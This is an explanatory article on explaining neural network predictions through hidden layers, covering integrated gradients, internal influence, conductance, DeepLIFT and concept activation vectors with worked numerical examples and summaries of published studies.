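# Explaining a neural network's predictions through its layers, neurons and concept activation vectors

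## From input features to the layers inside a network

Deep neural networks turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long series of intermediate calculations. Layer attribution, neuron attribution and concept activation vectors explain a prediction in terms of those calculations. Researchers can use them to measure how much each of a network's internal units contributed to the label, which parts of the photograph drove a given unit, and whether a concept that people can name, such as stripes, influenced the result. Several of the best-known methods date from 2017 and 2018 and grew out of an older kind of explanation, which scores the pixels or words of the input.

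### A network small enough to count

PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017), a beginner's tutorial for the programming library, builds a small image classifier. Its input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Its output is ten raw scores, called logits, one for each of ten classes (plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, can convert the logits into probabilities.

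Neurons lie between the pixels and the logits. A neuron, or unit, is one number that the network computes from the numbers in the layer below. The network multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most layers replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU function). Training sets the weights. A neuron's value for a particular picture is its activation. Neurons at the same stage of the calculation form a layer, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

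The tutorial's first hidden layer is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small detectors all over the picture. Each of its six detectors covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and fits into the picture at 28 by 28 positions, giving 784 neurons that together make up a channel (or filter). The whole layer has 4,704 neurons. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A second convolutional layer runs 16 detectors over the result, and more pooling leaves 16 channels of 5 by 5 values. These feed into a layer of 120 neurons and then one of 84, where position no longer has any meaning, followed by the ten logits.

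*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a convolutional layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell is a neuron. A slice can cover one channel at all positions, or all channels at one position. The choice of slice matters more as networks grow. Olah and colleagues count hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons in GoogLeNet, the image classifier used in their article and several other early papers, which is more than a person would want to look through.

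The gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If raising a neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the dog logit by 0.03, the gradient of the logit with respect to that neuron is 3. Deep-learning software can compute the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel and every hidden neuron in one backward pass through the network, and many attribution methods use these gradients.

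### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

A feature attribution scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) for its contribution to the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define this score relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of any signal. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. For image classifiers, they use a black image as the baseline. The tutorial's network expects pixel values from −1 to 1, so a black image has −1 for every value, while an array of zeros is mid-grey.

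The obvious way to score a feature is to multiply its value by its gradient, which is exact for linear models but can fail for deep networks. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum, so weight times value is what the feature added. Deep networks are not linear, and their outputs often level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, even though x is the function's only input.

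Integrated gradients, the method they propose, gets around this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), and the integral is the average gradient over all the blends of the two. A feature's score is that average multiplied by the distance the feature moved. In the levelling-off example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

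Integrated gradients scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets a user read a score as the amount a feature contributes to that difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

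For F = x₁·x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1, so multiplying by the distance 3 gives x₂ a score of 3 too. The scores sum to 6, the output. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the end point, 3 and 2, so it scores x₁ at 2 × 3 = 6 and x₂ at 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12, twice the output.

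A program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. The product example gives 3.15 per feature with 20 points and 3.01 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

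Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is split between the features still depends on the baseline and the method. If we move the baseline in the product example to (1, 1), the scores become 2 and 3, which add up to 6 − 1 = 5. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order of switching the features on, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who have a stake in the comparison, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method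 still depends on assumptions.

### What pixel scores leave out

Plotting the scores on the image gives a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The map shows where the evidence was, but not which visual feature the network used. A bright patch on a dog's head might reflect the shape of the ear, the texture of the fur or just its colour. Olah and colleagues doubt that pixels are the right unit, since a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and can change with brightness. They would rather know whether "floppy ear" mattered for the label "labrador retriever".

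Pixel scores also don't show how features combine. At (2, 3), x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 3 in both the product x₁·x₂ and the weighted sum 1.5x₁ + x₂. But the features interact only in the product, where either one contributes nothing if the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

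Maps are also hard to generalise from, because each one covers a single picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine two cat photographs, one with brighter ears on its map than the other, and ask how anyone could conclude from them how much ears matter for predicting cats. To find out, someone would have to go through the maps one by one.

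Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested this on VGG16, a larger image classifier, with five classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. They ranked the pixels of each picture by integrated gradients, switched them off in that order and recorded how fast the class score fell. They then repeated this with a single ranking, averaged over all pictures of the class. They ran the same comparison on the neurons of a hidden layer, ranked by a gradient-based measure of influence. The shared ranking worked almost as well as the individual ones for neurons, but not for pixels. This is to be expected, because a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph, while the same neurons respond to wheels in every picture.

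Saliency maps also don't let users ask about concepts of their own choosing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of questions people would like to ask about a classifier, such as whether the concept "human", "glass" or "paper" mattered, and which mattered more. Users have to guess the answers from the highlighted pixels. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reading saliency maps did little better than chance at telling which of two concepts a network relied on.

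### The turn to internal states

By 2017 several groups were studying the hidden layers instead, and some wanted to know what a given neuron responds to. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of this research by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), treats Network Dissection as the most prominent method of this kind. Bau and colleagues, who invented it, compared where a channel was active in a picture with where the picture's labels marked a concept, such as a head. Olah's group computed images that excite particular neurons of GoogLeNet and found that many of the neurons seem to match recognisable ideas. Neither technique measures whether the neuron affected a prediction.

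Leino and colleagues measured a neuron's influence by averaging the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron over whatever set of inputs the user wants to explain. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used conductance, the part of the integrated-gradients attribution that passes through a neuron. Olah and colleagues displayed each channel's contribution next to an image of what the channel detects.

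Kim and colleagues started from human concepts. In their method, the user collects example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and tests whether the network's score for "zebra" is sensitive to it. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this kind of approach because a network may represent things quite differently from a person, so nobody can be sure that a list of human concepts covers everything behind a prediction. They argue that scores for the network's own channels account for the whole prediction, though the explanations may be less intuitive. Kim and colleagues think an interpretation need not be perfect and will unavoidably miss some things.

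Even so, saliency maps remained the default. Lee and colleagues observed in 2023 that almost all recent surveys of explanation methods dealt mainly with these maps.

### Being active and contributing

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) introduced an open-source library of the same name that collects many of these methods for PyTorch models. The library's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the methods by what they score and what the score is a contribution to. The table's last column applies these categories to the small classifier, given a picture of a dog.

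| Captum's term | What receives a score | Contribution to | In the small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | Each input feature | The output | 3,072 scores for the dog logit |
| Layer attribution | Each neuron of a hidden layer | The output | 84 scores for the dog logit, if the user picks the last hidden layer |
| Neuron attribution | Each input feature | The activation of one hidden neuron | 3,072 scores for one of those 84 neurons |

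Layer attribution and neuron attribution are easy to confuse. Layer attribution shows which neurons in a layer mattered to the prediction, while neuron attribution shows which pixels drove a neuron the user has already picked. Both use nearly the same mathematics as input attribution. To apply integrated gradients to a single neuron, a program replaces the output F with the neuron's activation. To apply it to a layer, the program integrates along a path from the layer's activations for the baseline to its activations for the input.

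Layer attribution is useful because the most active neurons are not necessarily the ones that matter most. In the last step of the small classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of 84 activations plus a constant. Suppose that three of the neurons have activations of 4, 1 and 9, and that their weights for the dog logit are 0.5, −2 and 0. Measured against a baseline of zero activation, their contributions are 2, −2 and 0. The third neuron is the most active of the three but contributes nothing to the dog logit, and the second cancels out the support from the first. Activations alone cannot reveal this cancellation because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, a ReLU neuron can have a negative influence but never a negative activation. Captum's list of layer attribution methods blurs the distinction between activation and influence by including a method that just returns the activations.

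Leino and colleagues tested how much the difference matters in a real network. They kept some neurons in a 4,096-neuron layer of VGG16, chosen either by influence or by average activation, and set the rest to zero. They then measured recall, the share of a class's pictures that the reduced network still recognised, and reported the selection size that worked best for each method.

| Class | Full network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
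|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Both selections beat the full network, presumably because they leave out some neurons that favour rival classes, and no reduced network mistook another class for its own. But selecting by influence gives better results in every row, and the gap is wider when the selection is small. As few as 1% of the neurons, chosen by influence, could match the full network's performance. Selections by activation needed at least half the layer to do so, and at around 1% they recognised nothing. The comparison covers only five classes and one layer, but the differences are large.

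Deciding which number best measures "contribution" is harder. Olah and colleagues settled for activation times gradient, but remarked that no attribution method was clearly the right one. Activation times gradient is the hidden-layer version of the rule that gave 12 instead of 6 in the product example.

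## Choosing the output, the inputs and the layer to explain

Before scoring any neurons, a user has to decide which output to explain, for which inputs, and at which layer. Two people who choose differently can get different rankings from the same method on the same network without either making a mistake. Leino and colleagues name the three choices. The quantity of interest is the number to explain, such as the dog logit. The distribution of interest is the set of inputs to average over, with a weight for each. The slice is where the user cuts the network in two, usually at a layer.

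### The influence formula

A slice divides the network f into a lower part h, which turns an input x into the activations z = h(x), and an upper part g, which turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The influence of neuron j, written I_j, is an average gradient:

$$I_j=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here P is the distribution of interest, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs x drawn from it. We run each input through the network up to the cut, take the gradient of the quantity of interest with respect to neuron j, and average the gradients. For 100 equally weighted pictures, the result is the plain average of 100 gradients.

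Influence is a rate, so it differs from a contribution. If the user cuts the small classifier at its last hidden layer, the dog logit is a weighted sum and each neuron's influence is its weight. The three example neurons have influences of 0.5, −2 and 0 for any pictures, while their contributions of 2, −2 and 0 also depend on how active they were. Influences need not add up to the output, and Leino and colleagues see no reason to require this. They suspect that both kinds of score are useful.

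They also prove that the averaged gradient is the only measure that meets certain conditions they consider natural. One condition is that influence should depend only on how the network behaves on inputs from the distribution of interest, since its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is unpredictable. Integrated gradients can violate this condition because its path passes through partly darkened images that may look like nothing in the training data.

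### Logit or probability

The softmax computes the probability of class c from the logits as y_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what this does to gradients. For a neuron with activation a, their result can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a}=y_c\sum_{k\neq c}y_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}\right)$$

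The gradient of a class's probability is a sum of comparisons between that class and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability. If the network gives dog a probability of 0.6, cat 0.3 and horse 0.1, then in the gradient for dog, the comparison with cat has three times the weight of the comparison with horse.

The formula also shows that the gradient shrinks towards zero when a probability saturates, because the probabilities of the other classes shrink towards zero. With two classes, the factor in front of the comparison is 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Within one picture, this shrinks every neuron's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. In an average over a class, though, a picture with a probability of 50% counts about 250 times as much as one with a probability of 99.9%, so the result mostly describes the pictures classified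 with low confidence.

Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a neuron that raises all ten logits equally can have a large influence on the dog logit without affecting the prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add the same number to every logit, with the number depending on the neurons in one corner of the last pooling layer. Heatmaps for the logits became badly distorted, while the probabilities and their heatmaps stayed the same. Because the network was altered deliberately, this result doesn't show how much ordinary training shifts the logits in this way.

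In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an earlier comparison between explaining a class's logit and explaining its probability. They used a VGG16 network that identifies bird species, and pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They scored regions of each picture with Grad-CAM, a method that draws heatmaps from a convolutional layer, then blurred everything except the regions that counted in favour of a species. Before blurring, the second species had an average share of 0.29 of the top two species' combined probability. Keeping the regions that supported its logit raised this share to 0.46, and keeping those that supported its probability raised it to 0.76. For the most likely species, the share rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with the logit and 0.86 with the probability. The test favours the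 probability by design, because it measures how well an explanation separates the two species.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead tested how well attributions locate the relevant part of the input. Explaining logits worked better than explaining probabilities, both for simple gradients and for methods that integrate them. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but think that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. Integrated gradients is less affected by saturation because its path usually crosses the region where the probability is still changing.

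### One class or the difference between two

To explain why the network chose "dog" rather than "cat", we can use the difference between the two logits as the quantity of interest. Leino and colleagues call this a comparative explanation. The table also lists an invented cat-logit weight for each of the three example neurons.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for dog | Weight for cat | Contribution to dog | Contribution to dog minus cat |
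|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Third | 9 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 2.7 |

The first neuron contributes the most to the dog logit, but it contributes equally to the cat logit, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. It might respond to fur. The third neuron contributes nothing to the dog logit, but it is the main reason the dog logit is higher than the cat logit, because it lowers the cat logit.

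Leino and colleagues tried this on a photograph that VGG16 labelled "sports car". They cut the network at a middle convolutional layer (conv4_1) and displayed the parts of the picture that drove the most influential units. For the class "sports car" alone, these were the wheel and the side of the car. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the top unit highlighted the hard roof, as it did in most of their other examples. A person would also name the roof as the difference, but the evidence is a few pictures judged by eye.

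They subtracted probabilities, which can still saturate. A difference between logits avoids that problem, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it, but the user must choose the rival class. Eriksson and colleagues tested explanations in nine ImageNet networks by changing pixels slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Changes based on explanations of a single logit mainly raised that logit, while those based on explanations that subtracted the strongest rival or weighted all the rivals raised the probability and the accuracy. The runner-up is therefore a sensible default rival.

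### One picture, a class or a whole dataset

If the distribution of interest is a single picture, influence is the gradient at that picture and explains only that decision. Averaging the gradient over all pictures of dogs shows what the network generally relies on for dogs. Averaging over the whole dataset finds neurons that affect the dog logit across all kinds of pictures, including pictures of ships. A user can also average over the blends between a baseline and an input, which gives a measure close to integrated gradients.

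Averages are useful only if each unit means the same thing from one picture to the next. Leino and colleagues compared pixels with neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16 and found that only the neurons met this condition. The class score also fell faster when they switched off neurons than when they switched off pixels.

This favours explaining a class at a hidden layer, where one list of neurons can replace hundreds of separate maps. Leino and colleagues used such lists to pick the neurons for their reduced networks. But the test covered only one network, one layer and five randomly chosen classes, and the paper reports averaged curves without giving the number of pictures behind them. The faster fall for neurons is also hard to interpret, because neurons and pixels were ranked by different measures and switching off a neuron does a different kind of damage from switching off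 a pixel.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, tested a similar idea on a larger scale, with 20 ImageNet classes, three networks and 300 pictures. They grouped the pictures of each class by their neurons' contribution scores and took the centre of each group as a prototype. Each picture gets the neuron ranking of its nearest prototype, so all pictures of a class share one ranking if the class has only one prototype. Using more prototypes made no significant difference when the researchers removed all the neurons one after another, which supports the earlier result, but it helped when they removed only the top 10%. The most important neurons, which are the ones people look at, vary more within a class than the ranking as a whole.

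For example, some training pictures in the class "carton" contain cats sitting in cartons, and the network used cat features to predict "carton" for these pictures. Averaging over the class would dilute the influence of those features. Averaging can also hide a neuron's influence completely. If a neuron's gradient is +1 in half the pictures and −1 in the other half, its average gradient is 0, the same as that of a neuron that never matters. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recommends separating how often something is the most important factor in a class from how strongly it indicates the class.

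### Early and late layers

The layer determines what an explanation can be about. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used an automatic method to match neurons with words in four vision transformers, image networks in which even the first layer can combine information from the whole picture. The first layers mostly held colours, along with textures and materials, while the late layers mostly held objects, animals and plants. Someone looking for the influence of wheels in an early layer would therefore find colours and textures instead. The early layers also had many near-duplicate neurons. In one network, 19 neurons of the first layer got the label "green".

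In a late layer, a neuron that responds to whole dogs will certainly influence the dog logit, but knowing this explains little about how the network recognises dogs. Position also becomes coarser in later layers, down to a 5-by-5 grid in the small classifier. According to Captum's documentation, Grad-CAM users usually pick the last convolutional layer, which is late enough to represent objects and still has a grid of positions.

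The results of tests with concept activation vectors can depend heavily on the layer chosen. These vectors are directions in a layer's activations that stand for a human concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in the vector's direction raises the class's logit. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested stripes in ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Near the end of the network, stripes counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard". In earlier layers, the two classes seemed insensitive to stripes. A simple classifier could still detect stripes in every layer tested, so a test can miss a concept's effect on the prediction even in a layer where the concept is present.

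Nicolson and colleagues then tested 16 concepts against six classes and checked whether each layer's score was above or below the level for random directions. The layers split evenly in 2.1% of cases, and in 14% at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Serious conflicts are a minority, but they are common enough that testing a single layer can mislead. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that one layer is wrong.

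A layer can also fail to distinguish between concepts. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *GCAV* that at one late layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" and "zigzagged" scored high for "zebra", as did "striped". They propose merging the vectors from all layers into one, which reduced the spread of the "dotted" scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. But they trained the merged vector to reduce that spread, so the reduction doesn't show that the scores are right.

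### Neurons, channels and groups

In a convolutional layer, the user has to choose between single neurons and whole channels. A single neuron covers one detector at one position, so, like a pixel, it no longer represents a wheel once the wheel moves elsewhere in the photograph. The VGG16 comparison does not settle whether such neurons generalise, because it used a fully connected layer, whose neurons are not tied to positions. Summing a channel's scores over all positions solves the problem of movement but loses the location. If the channel supports the class in one part of the picture and opposes it in another, the scores can also cancel out and hide its influence.

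Larger groups carry a similar risk. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) examines several VGG16 channels that all respond to things like keyboard keys and round buttons. The channels contributed differently to "remote control" and "laptop computer" even though they seem redundant, so merging them would have hidden a distinction the network makes.

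Even a single neuron can be too coarse a unit to explain, because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers who study language models therefore replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of many. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the models' feed-forward layers gave explanations as sparse as those from autoencoder features. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, since using them doesn't require training a second network.

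### A short decision list

1. Write the question as a sentence. If it contains "rather than", explain the difference between the two logits. If no rival comes to mind, try the runner-up.
2. Before explaining a probability, check how close it is to 1. Near saturation, use logits or a method that starts from a baseline.
3. Use one picture to explain one decision and a class average to explain a class. Look for subgroups before trusting the average.
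4. Start late in the network for objects and their parts, and earlier for colours and textures. Repeat the analysis at several layers and report any disagreement.
5. In convolutional layers, score whole channels when comparing pictures, and keep the positions when location matters.

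## Scoring how much each neuron in a layer contributed

Once a user has chosen an output, an input and a layer, a layer attribution method gives every neuron in that layer a contribution score. The methods can disagree about both the size and the sign of a score, even in a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad F=\min(y_1,2)-y_2$$

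For the input (1, 2), the hidden neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. For the baseline (0, 0), both neurons and the output are 0, so the rise in output to be explained is 1. Raising y₁ above 2 has no further effect because of the term min(y₁, 2), which imitates the levelling-off common in deep networks.

| Score | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 4 |
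| Gradient times activation | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Internal influence | 0.67 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Conductance | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Of these four scores, only conductance sums to the change in the output.

### Activation, with and without the gradient

The simplest score is the activation y_j. It gives y₂ a score of +1, even though y₂ lowers the output. It also gives y₁ a score of 3, even though the output stops responding to y₁ above 2.

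Multiplying by the gradient at the input brings in the neuron's effect on the output:

$$\mathrm{GA}_j = y_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}$$

This corrects the sign of y₂. But y₁ now scores 0, because the output has levelled off and a small change in y₁ no longer affects it. A large change still would, since setting y₁ to zero would lower the output from 1 to −1.

The same score can also be far too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. When a neuron feeding into it has an activation of 9.9, the output and gradient are both 0, so the neuron scores 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient jumps to 1 and the neuron scores 10.1. The score is also prone to noisy fluctuations when the gradient comes from a single point, according to *Causal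 Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026).

None of this matters if the network is linear after the layer being scored, as it is after the last hidden layer of the small image classifier. Gradient times activation then gives each neuron's exact contribution relative to zero activation.

### Internal influence and the missing scale

Internal influence is the averaged gradient of Leino and colleagues, taken over the blends between the baseline x′ and the input x:

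$$\mathrm{Inf}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, y₁ equals 3α along the path, so the gradient with respect to y₁ is 1 until α reaches two thirds and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.67, so saturation no longer reduces y₁'s score to zero. But this score is a rate per unit of activation and doesn't account for the 3-unit rise in y₁.

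Rewriting the network can therefore change the influence score, even if the predictions stay the same. For example, if we multiply y₁ by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the influence of y₁ falls to 0.067, while its conductance remains 2.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call rates "local" attributions and amounts "global" ones. They illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The rates are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if the investor put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first accounts for $1,050 of the capital and the second for $100.

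A rate can also have the opposite sign to the amount. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a hidden unit y = −x whose value is also the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1, but the unit's internal influence is +1. They call this sign incorrect. It is correct as a rate, because raising the unit's value would raise the output, but here the unit's value fell. In a ReLU layer, the same mismatch occurs whenever a neuron is more active for the baseline than for the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues report wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

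### Conductance

Conductance supplies the missing scale by following the integrated-gradients attribution of each input feature through the neuron. For feature i and neuron y_j, it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{i}^{\,j}(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with both gradients taken at the blend x′ + α(x − x′). The first gradient measures how much the neuron affects the output, and the second how much the feature affects the neuron. The total conductance of a neuron is the sum over all input features. In the example, the formula gives four numbers:

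| | Through y₁ | Through y₂ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| x₂ | 1.33 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Total conductance | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary integrated-gradients score, and each column adds up to the neuron's total conductance. The row for x₂ shows that this input raised the output by 1.33 through one neuron and lowered it by 2 through the other, which can't be seen from its score of −0.67 alone.

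Dhamdhere and colleagues used the breakdown by feature to study negation in the sentiment network. For the input "this is not good", they found three filters with high conductance whose attribution fell mainly on "not good". They ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network and collected those in which any of the three had high conductance. Most of these sentences contained negations or words that weaken a statement, though there were some stray errors. A different set of filters handled "not bad".

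The breakdown takes a lot of computation. The small classifier has 3,072 input numbers and 4,704 neurons in its first hidden layer, so the second gradient alone has more than 14 million values at every point on the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives a shortcut that avoids most of this work when the goal is to find which neurons passed on the evidence from one part of a picture. At each point on the path, the program moves only the pixels in that part by one step, records how much each neuron changes, and multiplies the change by the neuron's gradient.

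### Total conductance as a path through the layer

The total is much cheaper than the breakdown. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that total conductance is the same thing as integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer along a particular path. The proof starts from the sum over features:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

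The gradient of F with respect to y_j is the same for every feature, so the sum can move inside the integral and apply to the other factors alone:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}(x_i-x_i')\right)d\alpha$$

Feature i moves along its straight path at the constant rate x_i − x_i′. By the chain rule, the bracket is therefore the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as α increases:

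$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The formula no longer contains the individual features. It multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation and adds up the products along the path that the layer's activations follow as the input changes. Completeness holds because, by the chain rule, the integrand summed over all the neurons in a layer is dF/dα, whose integral is F(x) − F(x′).

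Shrikumar and colleagues call the resulting procedure Neuron Integrated Gradients. For n steps it works as follows:

1. Create n + 1 evenly spaced inputs, from the baseline (step 0) to the actual input (step n).
2. Run each one through the network and record the activations of the chosen layer.
3. At steps 1 to n, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every neuron in the layer, which takes one backward pass per step.
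4. For each neuron and step, multiply the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step.
5. Add up the products for each neuron.
6. Compare the sum over all neurons with F(x) − F(x′), and use more steps if they differ too much.

With 10 steps, y₁ in the example rises by 0.3 per step. The first six steps take it to 1.8, with a gradient of 1. The seventh takes it to 2.1, where the gradient is 0, so the procedure leaves out the rise from 1.8 to 2, where the gradient is still 1, and gives y₁ a score of 1.8. With 100 steps the score is 1.98, closer to the exact value of 2. The score of y₂ is −1 in both cases, so the two scores add up to 0.8 with 10 steps and 0.98 with 100, instead of 1, and the check in step 6 detects the error.

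In step 4, the Captum source code instead uses the gradient at the start of each step. With evenly spaced points, this would give y₁ scores of 2.1 and 2.01, so two correct programs can produce slightly different scores if the number of steps is small. The check can also miss errors in different neurons that cancel out in the sum.

Evenly spaced steps waste computation where the output is flat, as it is over the last third of the path for y₁. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) uses Neuron Integrated Gradients on language models that rank search results. It also describes a refinement, Integrated Decision Gradients, that places most of its points where the model's decision changes.

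### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017, does without a path. A program runs the network once on the baseline, which they call the reference, and once on the input. It records how much every neuron changed between the two runs, Δy_j. Then it works backwards from the output and gives each neuron a multiplier m_j, its contribution per unit of change, so that the score is

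$$C_j=m_j\,\Delta y_j$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. Across several layers, the program multiplies the multipliers along each path to the output and adds the products, as it would with gradients.

In the example, min(y₁, 2) rises from 0 to 2 while y₁ rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier of y₁ is 2/3 and its score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. The multiplier and score of y₂ are both −1. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as conductance here, and because its backward pass already goes through the hidden layers, scoring them takes no extra computation.

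Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that at each nonlinear function it uses the average slope between the reference and the actual value instead of the slope at the actual value. DeepLIFT therefore approximates integrated gradients in one step. The results can differ because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of the average slopes. In their experiments, the two methods usually agreed closely, especially on simple models.

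They diverged in recurrent networks with gates, which multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At the input (3, 2), both factors are 2 and the output is 4. With a zero reference, their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each factor a score of 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 8. Gradient times input double counts products in the same way.

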